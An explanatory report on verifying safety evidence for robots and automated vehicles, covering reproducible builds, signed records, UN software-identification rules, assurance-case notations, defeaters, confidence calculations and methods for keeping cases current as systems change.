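With a reproducible build, an auditor doesn't have to trust the build server. Anyone who has the same source code, tools and settings can rebuild the program and get an identical file, bit for bit. If the auditor's copy has the hash c, the program came from that source code. Making a build reproducible can take work, because build tools often insert the date or a folder name into the program. The auditor also needs the source code, though the developer could let them rebuild the program at its offices. A matching hash doesn't rule out a fault in the compiler, since both builds used the same one.

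Trained networks are harder to reproduce. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow over a long training run. An auditor who repeats the training will usually get different weights and a different hash, so the auditor has to rely on signed records of the original run.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The driverless shuttle's list should include both the weights and the file with the detection threshold.

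### Lists of components

Most of the code in a robot comes from other people. A software bill of materials lists these components, usually with their versions, suppliers and hashes. When someone finds a dangerous bug in a library, the developer can search the lists for releases that contain it, and an auditor can check whether the developer did so.

The two main formats for a bill of materials are SPDX 3 and CycloneDX, and both can also describe AI models and datasets. A bill of materials for the shuttle's detector might name the public network the developer started from, the training images and their licences.

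A signed list can still be incomplete. The tools that generate these lists often read the files where programmers declare the libraries they use, so they can miss code copied in by hand. An auditor can look for such code in the source or the finished program.

### Checking what is in the vehicle

All of these records concern files on a developer's computers. To connect them to a car on the road, an auditor can use the RXSWIN, an identifier provided for in UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, which has been in force since January 2021. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering.

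For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer must keep a register of all the relevant software before and after every update, with versions and integrity data such as hashes. This gives an auditor a way to check whether the tested version is the deployed one:

1. Read the RXSWIN from a vehicle, normally through the diagnostic port.
2. Look it up in the manufacturer's register and note the versions and hashes.
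3. Compare those hashes with the ones in the signed test records.
4. Ask the manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle's control units contain that software.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it the auditor has only compared two sets of documents. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to have a process for checking that the software versions on a component match the RXSWIN. A version number doesn't prove which software is installed, so an auditor should also ask for a hash of the installed software where the hardware can provide one.

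The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to a new approval or an extension of the old one. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run slightly different software, so the auditor also needs the exact versions.

The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2025) dates the latest series of amendments to the UN forum's November 2025 session. Under one reading, raised in a later question about interpretation and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates vehicles already on the road needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system. In September 2026 a UN working party discussed adding software identification to about a dozen regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane keeping, and left the text for its next session, according to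 GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026).

Regulation No. 156 covers road vehicles, trailers and tractors, so it doesn't apply to the pump-hall robot. The robot's developer could still copy the idea by having the robot display the hash of its program when it starts.

### Genuine records of badly chosen tests

A valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. As with the mine drone's signed log of 200 flights, an engineer still has to judge whether the developer designed the test well, chose it honestly and ran it often enough.

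Selective reporting is especially hard to detect because every record in the package can be true. Suppose a requirement allows the robot to stop too close to a person in at most 3% of simulated runs. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the requirement. If the true rate is 4%, a series of 100 runs has a 1.7% chance of containing no failures. But simulated runs are easy to repeat, and a developer who carries out 50 such series has a 57% chance of getting at least one without a failure. They could then submit that series, properly signed and timestamped, and leave out the other 4,900 runs, including about 200 failures.

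To guard against selective reporting, the developer registers tests before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The developer writes down the scenarios, number of runs, software version, pass criterion and rule for excluding runs, then enters a hash of this plan in a public log. The auditor later asks for the result of every registered plan, including any the developer left out of its report.

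A developer could still run all 50 series in private, note the random seeds of the clean one and register only that series. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the seeds after the developer has registered the plan. The private runs then don't help, and the chance that the registered series is clean goes back to 1.7%.

Physical tests don't have seeds, so the auditor needs another way to notice missing runs. The robot's emergency-stop counter may help. If it rose by 430 during a campaign with 400 recorded tests, the developer has to explain the other 30 stops.

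### Proving facts about confidential files

A developer may refuse to hand over the files that an auditor most wants to check. A commitment helps and takes very little effort. The developer joins the file to a secret random number and publishes the hash of the two together. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file, but the developer can't substitute another file later. The random number matters when a file has few possible contents. Without it, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched.

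A hash tree also lets the auditor check a sample. The pump-hall robot's developer could commit to each of its 40,000 labelled scans and publish the root. The auditor would then pick 50 scans at random, and the developer would show those 50 with 16 hashes for each. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. The developer can't correct the labels after hearing which scans the auditor wants, and the other 39,950 scans stay private.

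Trusted hardware lets an auditor check a whole confidential model. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement that includes the program's hash. The auditor and the shuttle's developer could agree on an evaluation program, run it on the confidential detector and receive a signed count of missed pedestrians.

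This protection slows computation only slightly. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced the output speed of Llama 2 language models by less than 10% on Intel processors and by 4% to 8% on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. With a 10% reduction, an evaluation that normally takes ten hours would take about eleven.

This method is weaker if the developer owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts its signing keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A dishonest developer could use such a key to forge the signed count. The evaluation should therefore run on a machine that the auditor or an independent company controls.

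A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result. It keeps chosen inputs secret and doesn't depend on special hardware. The shuttle's developer would first commit to the detector's weights. The auditor would then supply 5,000 new images, and the developer would return the detections with a proof that the committed weights had produced them. Because the commitment came first, the developer could not have trained the detector on those images.

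Such proofs still require a lot of computation. Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system, zkGPT, could prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds, whereas the run itself takes well under a second. If each image took 25 seconds, proving all 5,000 would take about 35 hours, which is slow but feasible for one release. This is a rough estimate, because a pedestrian detector has a different structure from GPT-2 and may be larger or smaller.

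The proof may also be about a slightly different network. Most of these proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights first. Rounding can change a few detections, so the auditor needs to know whether the shuttle runs the rounded version or the original.

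## The argument that connects evidence to a safety claim

The developer has to explain why a robot is safe, usually in an assurance case, because genuine records alone don't show this, however many there are. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that guidelines such as DO-178C essentially specify only the evidence to produce, without explaining why it is enough.

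### From one claim to two pieces of evidence

Suppose the pump-hall robot's developer wants to argue that the robot stops before reaching a person. A small case could have seven parts:

- Claim C1: the robot stops at least half a metre from any person.
- Context: the hall is dry and lit, with no maintenance under way. The robot travels at up to 1 metre per second, and people walk at up to 1.6.
- Strategy: argue separately about seeing the person and about stopping, then compare the distances.
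- Sub-claim C2: the scanner detects a person in clear view 4 metres away.
- Sub-claim C3: after detecting someone, the robot stops within 1.3 seconds and 0.8 metres.
- Evidence E1, for C2: a report on detection-distance tests.
- Evidence E2, for C3: a log of 25 real stops from full speed, with an average stopping distance of 0.74 metres.

The calculation from earlier connects the two sub-claims to C1. The robot needs 3.38 metres and the scanner gives it 4.

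Engineers usually draw such a case in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, claims are "goals" and pieces of evidence are "solutions". One kind of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects the goal to its context and assumptions. A marker shows which goals the developer has not yet supported.

Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), from the British safety company Adelard, puts an argument node between a claim and its sub-claims. It has five standard kinds of step. A concretion makes a claim more precise, for example by replacing "before reaching a person" with "at least half a metre from any person". Comparing 3.38 metres with 4 metres is a calculation. The other three split a claim into parts, substitute an equivalent claim, or attach evidence. Each step can have a side claim that gives the conditions under which the reasoning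 works, which here would include the walking speed.

Rushby finds that GSN focuses more on the structure of an argument and CAE more on its justification. He also criticises both for leaving parts of their meaning undefined or dependent on the software. For example, GSN lets one team rely on a claim that another team defined in a separate module, but no tool checks that both teams understand it the same way.

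The third format, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), is a data model from the Object Management Group, a standards body, for storing a case in a form that software can process. A SACM file has separate packages for arguments, artifacts and terminology. GSN and CAE diagrams traditionally refer to a test report by name, while an argument in SACM can point to an artifact entry that records the report file's type and location.

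### Three questions about every link

An auditor has to ask different questions about the arrow from E2 to C3 than about the arrow from C3 to C1, although the two look similar on the diagram.

The auditor first has to know whether E2 is genuine. Signatures, timestamps and public logs can settle most of this.

Next, the auditor has to decide whether E2 shows that C3 is true. C3 is about every stop, but E2 gives only an average over 25 stops, a few of which could have been 0.85 metres. The tests may also have used new brakes on a clean floor.

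Finally, C2 and C3 together may not imply C1. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a pump 2 metres ahead. C2 and C3 are both still true, since C2 covers only people in clear view. But the robot needs 3.38 metres, so it gets too close. The case needs another sub-claim, perhaps that the robot slows down near pumps, because more braking tests would not make C2 and C3 imply C1.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl on autonomous systems that use machine learning. One template makes the link from evidence to claim more explicit by splitting it into two sub-claims, that a report purports to show X and that the report is trustworthy. The developer can support the second with evidence of competent staff, a good process, version control and security.

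Arguing that each piece of evidence is trustworthy can go on forever, because a certificate of the test engineer's competence is also evidence that somebody has to trust. The Adelard team suggests that a developer could argue for trustworthiness once, in a branch that the whole case shares. This avoids much repetition, but a single problem in that branch, such as a stolen signing key, would undermine most of the case.

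Adelard also recommends that the claim directly above a piece of evidence be an agreed fact. The claim above E2 would be "the robot stopped in 0.74 metres on average in 25 tests". The developer would put "the robot always stops within 0.8 metres" one level higher, where a reviewer can see and challenge the inference from 25 stops to all stops.

### Cases that point into engineering files

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method of the same name for developing a system and its assurance case together. It also describes a supporting tool, ACME, which stores cases in SACM. Each artifact entry in ACME can include a short query that opens the engineering file and checks something in it.

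One query reads a spreadsheet of possible failures in a sensor's power supply. The safety-related parts in the published fragment have a combined rate of 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous single faults that no safety mechanism catches. The query calculates 1 − 8.5/129 = 93.4% and compares the result with a target of 90%.

The main example is an underwater vehicle that works in an enclosed pond. Its Last Response Engine is software that sits between the operator and the autopilot and steps in to avoid collisions. The case claims that when this software senses a nearby fixed obstacle, it tells the autopilot to enter a high-caution mode and slow to 0.1 metres per second. Three of its sub-claims have evidence:

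- The software activates the high-caution mode when there is a risk of collision. A query checks a RoboChart model for the right transitions between modes.
- It then sends the command to slow down. The evidence is an action in the same model.
- It cannot deadlock, meaning freeze with no possible next step. The evidence is a proof that ACME sends to Isabelle to check.

When the proof failed in a demonstration, ACME put an error marker on that piece of evidence in the diagram.

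The queries also need checking. The study's text describes a search for transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code searches for t4, t6 and t7. This may be only a misprint, but a query that searches for the wrong transitions can pass when it should fail. The researchers also left several claims unsupported for now, including the claim that the real software matches the model. The published part of the case therefore supports conclusions only about the model.

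To test whether the method saves time, Wei and colleagues asked three engineers to develop the same two subsystems. One worked by hand, one used general modelling tools and one used ACME. For a power supply unit, they took 505, 262 and 87 minutes respectively. These totals understate the gap between the first two engineers, because the one working by hand could not do the last two steps, which evaluate the case during operation. The first five steps alone took 505, 185 and 83 minutes.

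One engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers. The study also measured how quickly they worked, but did not test whether an independent reviewer would find fewer mistakes in the case made with ACME.

ACME can handle projects of a realistic size. It evaluated the largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in about four seconds. It ran out of memory only on an artificial set of 569 million elements.

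### Claims derived from tool runs

The Evidential Tool Bus builds much of the assurance case by running tools. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) tried it on an automated valet parking system that must not let a moving car hit a pedestrian.

The engineers first write the argument as rules in Datalog, a logic language. A rule's conclusion holds if all its conditions hold. The top rule's conclusion is that the parking system is safe, and its conditions are that the requirements are valid, each component is safe and the complete system passes its own checks. The software works down through the rules until it reaches claims that a tool can support. It runs the tool, stores the output under a hash and records the claim. The result is either a complete list of claims or a pointer to the step that failed.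 A supplier can run its tools on its own computers and contribute the results.

An auditor can therefore find out which tool and files each claim is based on, but still has to check what the files contain. One tool in the study, OpenSBT, searches for scenarios in which the car behaves dangerously and outputs the tests that failed. A short program called a wrapper connects OpenSBT to the tool bus. In the published version, the wrapper records the testing claim as soon as it has stored the output, without checking whether it contains any failures. The claim could then count towards the safety of the whole system even if the output listed a dozen simulated collisions.

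Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims were valid, such as the claim that OpenSBT had found all the failures. A stricter rule could require the list of failures to be empty or every failure to have a documented fix.

Aviation companies have also tried the approach. Shankar, Kim and colleagues used a newer version of the tool bus with the RACK database on an industrial workflow (*Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction*, 2024).

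### Recording doubts as defeaters

A case made only of supporting arguments gives reviewers no place to record their objections. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby addressed this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing existing methods work poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. They want developers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think its support is inadequate.

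*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle a doubt, or defeater, once somebody has raised it. Suppose a reviewer attaches the defeater "the brakes in these tests were new" to C3. Until somebody investigates, the software treats C3, and therefore C1, as unsupported.

The developer measures a robot with worn brakes and finds that it decelerates at only 0.75 metres per second squared. As calculated earlier, it needs 4.08 metres of warning at that rate, and the scanner provides only 4. The defeater is "sustained", so the developer has to change the robot or the case. The developer could test the brakes every week and replace them before the deceleration falls below 1 metre per second squared. The defeater would then no longer apply, but it would stay in the file as a comment so that the next reviewer who thinks of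 worn brakes can see the answer.

If the defeater had been wrong, for example because the weak braking came from a loose cable on the test robot, the developer could have refuted it with another defeater.

The developer can also accept a small enough doubt as a residual risk, but these risks can accumulate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) suggests that 10 minor unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

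Some engineers prefer eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons the top claim could be false and refute each one. The conclusion depends on how complete the list is, so an auditor should ask how the developer searched for those reasons.

### Why confidence does not simply multiply

Many people want a single figure for their confidence in the top claim. Suppose C1 depends on three sub-claims, and an auditor is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

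Dependence can raise or lower this figure. If all three rely on the same distance gauge, and only a fault in the gauge could make them false, they are true or false together, so the chance that all are true is 0.95. If at most one can be false at a time, the chance is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 0.85.

The figure changes much more if the sub-claims are three separate reasons to believe the same thing, such as a test, a proof and an inspection of the same function. The conclusion then fails only if all three fail. If the doubts about them are independent, confidence is 1 − 0.05³, or about 0.9999.

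Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence or adding up doubts, but no longer recommend either for general use. Both methods always give very low confidence in the top claim, and the results depend little on the argument's structure. For example, multiplying the confidence in 50 independent sub-claims at 99% each gives about 61%. Their newer method chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims are related. The table shows the results for three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

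| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
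| All address the same doubts, independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second sub-claim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example of sub-claims that build on one another. The main claim was that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This required detecting a new kind of cyberattack, revising the safety case and taking the system offline, with estimated confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Multiplying these estimates gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider multiplication exact here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. According to the study, Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

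The newer method can still give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods are independent. But the assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, so they multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. If the only doubt is whether the methods overlap, the 89.5% makes sense only as a lower bound, because confidence should never fall below the original 95%. Averaging 99.5% and 95%, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gives about 99%.

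The evidence may also contribute little to a high figure. In another of their examples, with invented probabilities, the assessors are 98.5% sure that some software is correct before testing and 99.5% sure after it passes. Correct software would pass the tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct. An auditor should ask for this comparison as well as the final percentage.

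### Critics of confidence figures

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods. Only two came with any empirical assessment. The rest relied on worked examples with plausible answers, so Graydon and Holloway looked for small changes to the examples that would make the answers implausible, and found them for nine of the twelve methods.

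One example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Averages can also hide a weak sub-claim. If one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. But if the developer divides the stronger one into ten pieces, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

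Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and resolved its defeaters. A sub-claim with 50% confidence would not reach that stage. In the hazard example, their formula multiplies by confidence in the list, so 0.01% confidence in the list would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing. They consider the ten-piece example contrived because each piece would have less evidence to support it and so deserve less than 95% confidence.

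These are good answers to the counterexamples, but they rely mostly on the reviewers' judgment that the argument is sound. They also don't provide the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the figures as a supplement to logical review and concede that few practitioners in published surveys are enthusiastic about them.

The figures are probably most useful for deciding where to work next. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use them to find the parts of a case where more confidence would most raise confidence in the top claim. An error of a few percentage points matters less here than in deciding whether to release a robot.

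### Do assurance cases improve judgment?

Developers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. Critics say that safety cases encourage this bias, as the Nimrod safety case did. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of it.

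The usual reply is that defeaters counteract the bias. In its templates, Adelard also suggests writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Both should work better when the person looking for faults has no stake in the release, because a developer under pressure can raise and refute easy doubts while leaving out a difficult one.

There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers make better decisions with an assurance case than with the same documents alone. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) said that cases helped people from different disciplines communicate about safety. They also complained of poor tools, weak links to the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced staff. These are opinions about usefulness, and a persuasive but wrong case might also seem useful to the people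 who work with it.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* observes that companies often keep their assurance cases confidential, so the benefits are rarely measured. The study therefore built a case for part of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. This took negligible time compared with developing the system, and the search for defeaters revealed doubts that the existing documentation had not made explicit. The result is encouraging, but a single case study can't show how often an assurance case would change reviewers' decisions.

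Researchers could directly test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find faults. They could plant known faults in the evidence for a system, give half the reviewers an assurance case and the other half only the documents, and count the faults each group finds.

### Language models that draft and criticise cases

Researchers have used language models, mostly from OpenAI's GPT series, to draft assurance cases in GSN and to suggest defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that no earlier work had used language models to review a finished case, and set out to do so by giving a model formal rules for GSN. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presented practical experience with generating defeaters.

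Work in 2026 has turned to what engineers should do with the suggested defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to automatically judge the quality of those written by models.

The quality of the doubts matters because a model can produce them much faster than people can resolve them. Suppose a model suggests 60 defeaters for the pump-hall robot's case and six of them are important. If an engineer spends 20 minutes on each of the 60, the review takes 20 hours. That could still be worthwhile if one of the six concerns the worker behind the pump. To find out what a model misses, a developer can remove known sub-claims from an old case and check whether the model identifies the gaps.

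Using a model to draft the argument is riskier than using it to criticize one. An engineer can discard a poor defeater, but a link to the wrong test may go unnoticed in a well-written sub-claim until the audit. A model asked to argue that the robot is safe also has the same one-sided task as a human author. It is therefore sensible to have a different model, or preferably a person, look for defeaters, and to record in the case which parts a model wrote.

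## Keeping the links valid when the system changes

An assurance case describes one version of a system, and the developer may release another a month later. The old test reports remain accurate, but some no longer support claims about the new version. Engineers use impact analysis to work out which evidence a change affects.

### A new camera for the shuttle

Suppose the developer of the driverless shuttle fits a new camera with four times as many pixels. The analysis has five steps:

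1. Record exactly what changed, including any software that came with the camera.
2. Follow the trace links from the camera and mark them as suspect. A suspect link is one that a person has to check again because something at one end has changed.
3. Decide which evidence to renew.
4. Decide which evidence to keep, and write down the reason.
5. Create a new baseline, a fixed set of versions that includes the new evidence and the evidence carried over.

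| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for 5,000 pedestrians | Renew | The images came from the old camera |
| Time from image to brake command | Renew | The computer has more pixels to process |
| Camera model in the simulator | Renew | It imitates the old lens and sensor |
| Braking distance after the command | Keep | Brakes, tyres and weight are the same |
| Proof about the battery controller | Keep | The code is the same and the assumptions still hold |

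The battery controller sends the shuttle back to its depot when 3 kilowatt-hours of charge remain. The engineers proved that this is always enough, assuming that the trip takes at most half an hour, the motors use at most 5 kilowatts and the electronics use at most 0.9. Under these assumptions, the trip uses at most 0.5 × 5.9 = 2.95 kilowatt-hours. The new camera adds 5 watts to the 0.8 kilowatts that the electronics currently use, which is still below the 0.9-kilowatt limit, so the developer keeps the proof.

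But suppose the computer needs another 0.4 kilowatts to process the larger images. The electronics now use about 1.2 kilowatts and the trip can take 3.1 kilowatt-hours, so the shuttle could run flat on the way to the depot. The proof is still mathematically correct, but one of its assumptions is false. The developer thought of the extra processing when planning the timing tests, but nobody had recorded a link between image size and power use. Step 2 follows only recorded links, so the engineers got no further than the camera's data sheet.

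The developer could have caught this by measuring the whole vehicle's power use after every hardware change. Marking everything as suspect would also work, but it would mean repeating many tests whose results still held. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review which found that existing impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic in this way, and that keeping safety cases up to date is mostly manual, costly and prone to error.

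### The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework

The Trustable Software Framework (TSF) is an open-source method, with a software tool, for keeping an assurance case up to date with the code. The British software company Codethink made it public in February 2025. It became an Eclipse Foundation project that April, according to *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* (Albertella and Krippner, 2025).

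The developer writes the case as single-sentence statements that must each be clearly true or false. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)*, a link from statement A to statement B means that A can be true only if B is. At the bottom of the case, a statement either refers to an artifact, such as a test result, or counts as an assumption. The developer stores all of this in the version-control system Git, usually next to the code.

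TSF's tool, trudag, keeps a hash of every statement and link. If an engineer edits a statement or a file it refers to, the hash no longer matches and trudag marks the statement as suspect. Editing a statement also makes its links suspect. A person then has to decide whether the suspect statements and links still hold, because trudag can't check the logic of the argument.

Each piece of evidence gets a score between 0 and 1, either from experts who estimate the probability that the statement is true or from a program called a validator. The score of a higher statement is the average of the scores below it. Suppose a statement scores 0.75 because the four below it score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and then a change makes the link to the weakest one suspect. The documentation of score-json, a software library that uses TSF, describes leaving out suspect links, which would raise the average to 0.9.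 Since October 2025, trudag has counted them as zero, which lowers it to about 0.68. The newer rule is much better, because an unreviewed change should not increase confidence.

Like other averages of confidence, the score can also hide a weak statement. By TSF's definition of a link, a statement is false if any of its supporting statements is false. But if one of 100 supporting statements is false and scores 0, and the other 99 score 1, the statement they support still scores 0.99. The Eclipse Foundation acknowledges that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a statement is more likely to be true, and recommends looking at long-term trends.

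Codethink uses TSF for CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system for safety-related software. Sam Thursfield, an engineer there, warns against reading much into the overall score. In Thursfield's *TSF process feedback, part 3*, one failed reference lowers the overall score by 0.25 in a branch with two statements, but by only 0.005 in a branch with 100. The size of the drop doesn't reflect how much the branch matters. Thursfield also notes that trudag detects changes to outside files only when somebody runs it.

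The team releases CTRL OS every month with an up-to-date assurance case, according to Thursfield's *TSF process feedback, part 4*. When a change makes an expert's score suspect, the engineer who made the change first marks the statement as reviewed. Another reviewer then notices the change in a comparison report and asks the expert to look at it. Marking the statement as reviewed removes the warning from the file before the expert has seen the evidence, so an auditor should also ask for the expert's reply. Eclipse Foundation's *Managing Statements for safety-related Software* requires the author and the two kinds of reviewer to be different people.

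These reviews mean the team rarely has to reverse a bad change, but they slow development. Thursfield reports that removing a space from one line can require four reviewers.

### The 2025 continuous-assurance framework

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a single assurance case that covers design, operation and later changes. So far they have built only the design part, which they tried on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four waypoints, slows down if radiation passes one threshold and halts if it passes a higher one. The team used FDR to check that the safety controller can't deadlock, and PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of completing the mission.

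Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the PRISM2GSN plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new GSN argument with one sub-goal for each property. Engineers still have to link the FDR results by hand.

As described, the plugin monitors the properties file but not the model. In the published model, each full-speed move uses 20% of the battery, and the robot aborts its mission if less than 30% is left before the last move. Suppose an engineer learns that the battery has aged and changes the 20% to 25%. The robot would then have only 25% left after three full-speed moves, so it could never finish at full speed. The assurance case would still show the old chance of success until somebody saved the properties file.

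Automatic updates also can't correct a badly written property. One property is supposed to require that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode, but the published formula requires that the robot, with probability 1, meets critical radiation and enters that mode. The chance of critical radiation is about 2% per move, or at most 8% per mission, so PRISM should find the formula false even if the controller works perfectly.

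For the operating phase, engineers would attach conditions to individual goals, such as an assumption to monitor or a minimum confidence of 0.95. If the robot broke a condition, the software would reopen the goal. A monitor on the shuttle's electronics would detect the extra 0.4 kilowatts on the first day of service. After a change, engineers would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use cost estimates to decide what to recheck first. Engineers currently add the conditions by hand, and the monitors and impact analysis are future work.

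### ENTRUST

Some software changes its own settings while it runs, which leaves no time for an engineer to review each change. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents the ENTRUST method for such systems. Before release, engineers verify the controller that will make the changes and write an assurance case with gaps for facts they can't know yet. During operation, the controller checks possible settings against the requirements and fills the gaps with the results.

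The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. In one simulated test, the third sensor slowed from four measurements per second to one. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres. The controller compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, switched to the first two sensors and increased the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. If the controller finds no suitable combination within two seconds, it must stop the vehicle.

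ENTRUST saves a new version of the assurance case after each change, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle chose its settings. But the method assumes that the vehicle and its requirements are already correct, and the controller can choose only among options that its designers modelled. A new type of sensor would need new models and another round of engineering.

| Approach | Tested on | Still manual |
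|---|---|---|
| TSF | Linux-based operating system with monthly releases | Judging links, expert scores, writing validators |
| Continuous-assurance framework | Model of a nuclear inspection robot | Linking FDR results, adding conditions to goals |
| ENTRUST | Simulated underwater vehicle; prototype currency-trading system | Adapting the argument template, assembling the controller, deployment |

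None of these tests involved a physical robot, and none measured how often the method misses a dependency like the shuttle's power use.

### Events that should reopen a claim

Some changes happen without anyone editing a file. The shuttle's developer should reopen the relevant claim after any of these events:

- A collision, near miss or emergency stop has a cause that isn't in the hazard log.
- A measurement contradicts an assumption, such as the limit on power use.
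- The shuttle operates outside its ODD, for instance because it failed to notice rain.
- Something happens more often than the hazard analysis assumed.
- A supplier reports a defect, or another company's vehicle fails in a way that the shuttle could too.

An event can matter even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose the hazard analysis assumes that mud blocks the camera once every 10,000 kilometres, and the fleet records six blockages in its first 20,000 kilometres, when the developer should have expected two. If the assumption were correct, six or more would occur only about 1.7% of the time, so the developer should reopen the claim rather than wait for a blockage near a pedestrian.

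### Reporting and modifications under the 2026 UN rules

To support monitoring after release, the January 2026 draft of the UN rules required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences" and to equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft guidance on the rules includes a part on this monitoring.

UN vehicle regulations normally require a manufacturer to notify the approval authority of changes to an approved type. The authority can then let the approval stand, extend it or ask for more tests. For automated driving, it is less clear how large a software change must be to need outside review. In May 2026, the UN working group's lists of remaining topics still included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When the UN forum adopted the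 rules in June, it also agreed to continue the follow-up work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its driving network every month should therefore ask its approval authority early which changes the authority wants to see.

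### Approving updates in advance

Some developers want an outside assessor to approve their process for changing a system, so that each change doesn't need a new assessment. The certification company exida agreed to this for CTRL OS. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) explains that exida had audited Codethink's modification process, so modified versions that follow it don't need reassessment. Instead, exida checks them later in periodic surveillance audits. Codethink (2025) announced in October that exida had also assessed TSF itself, with a positive result.

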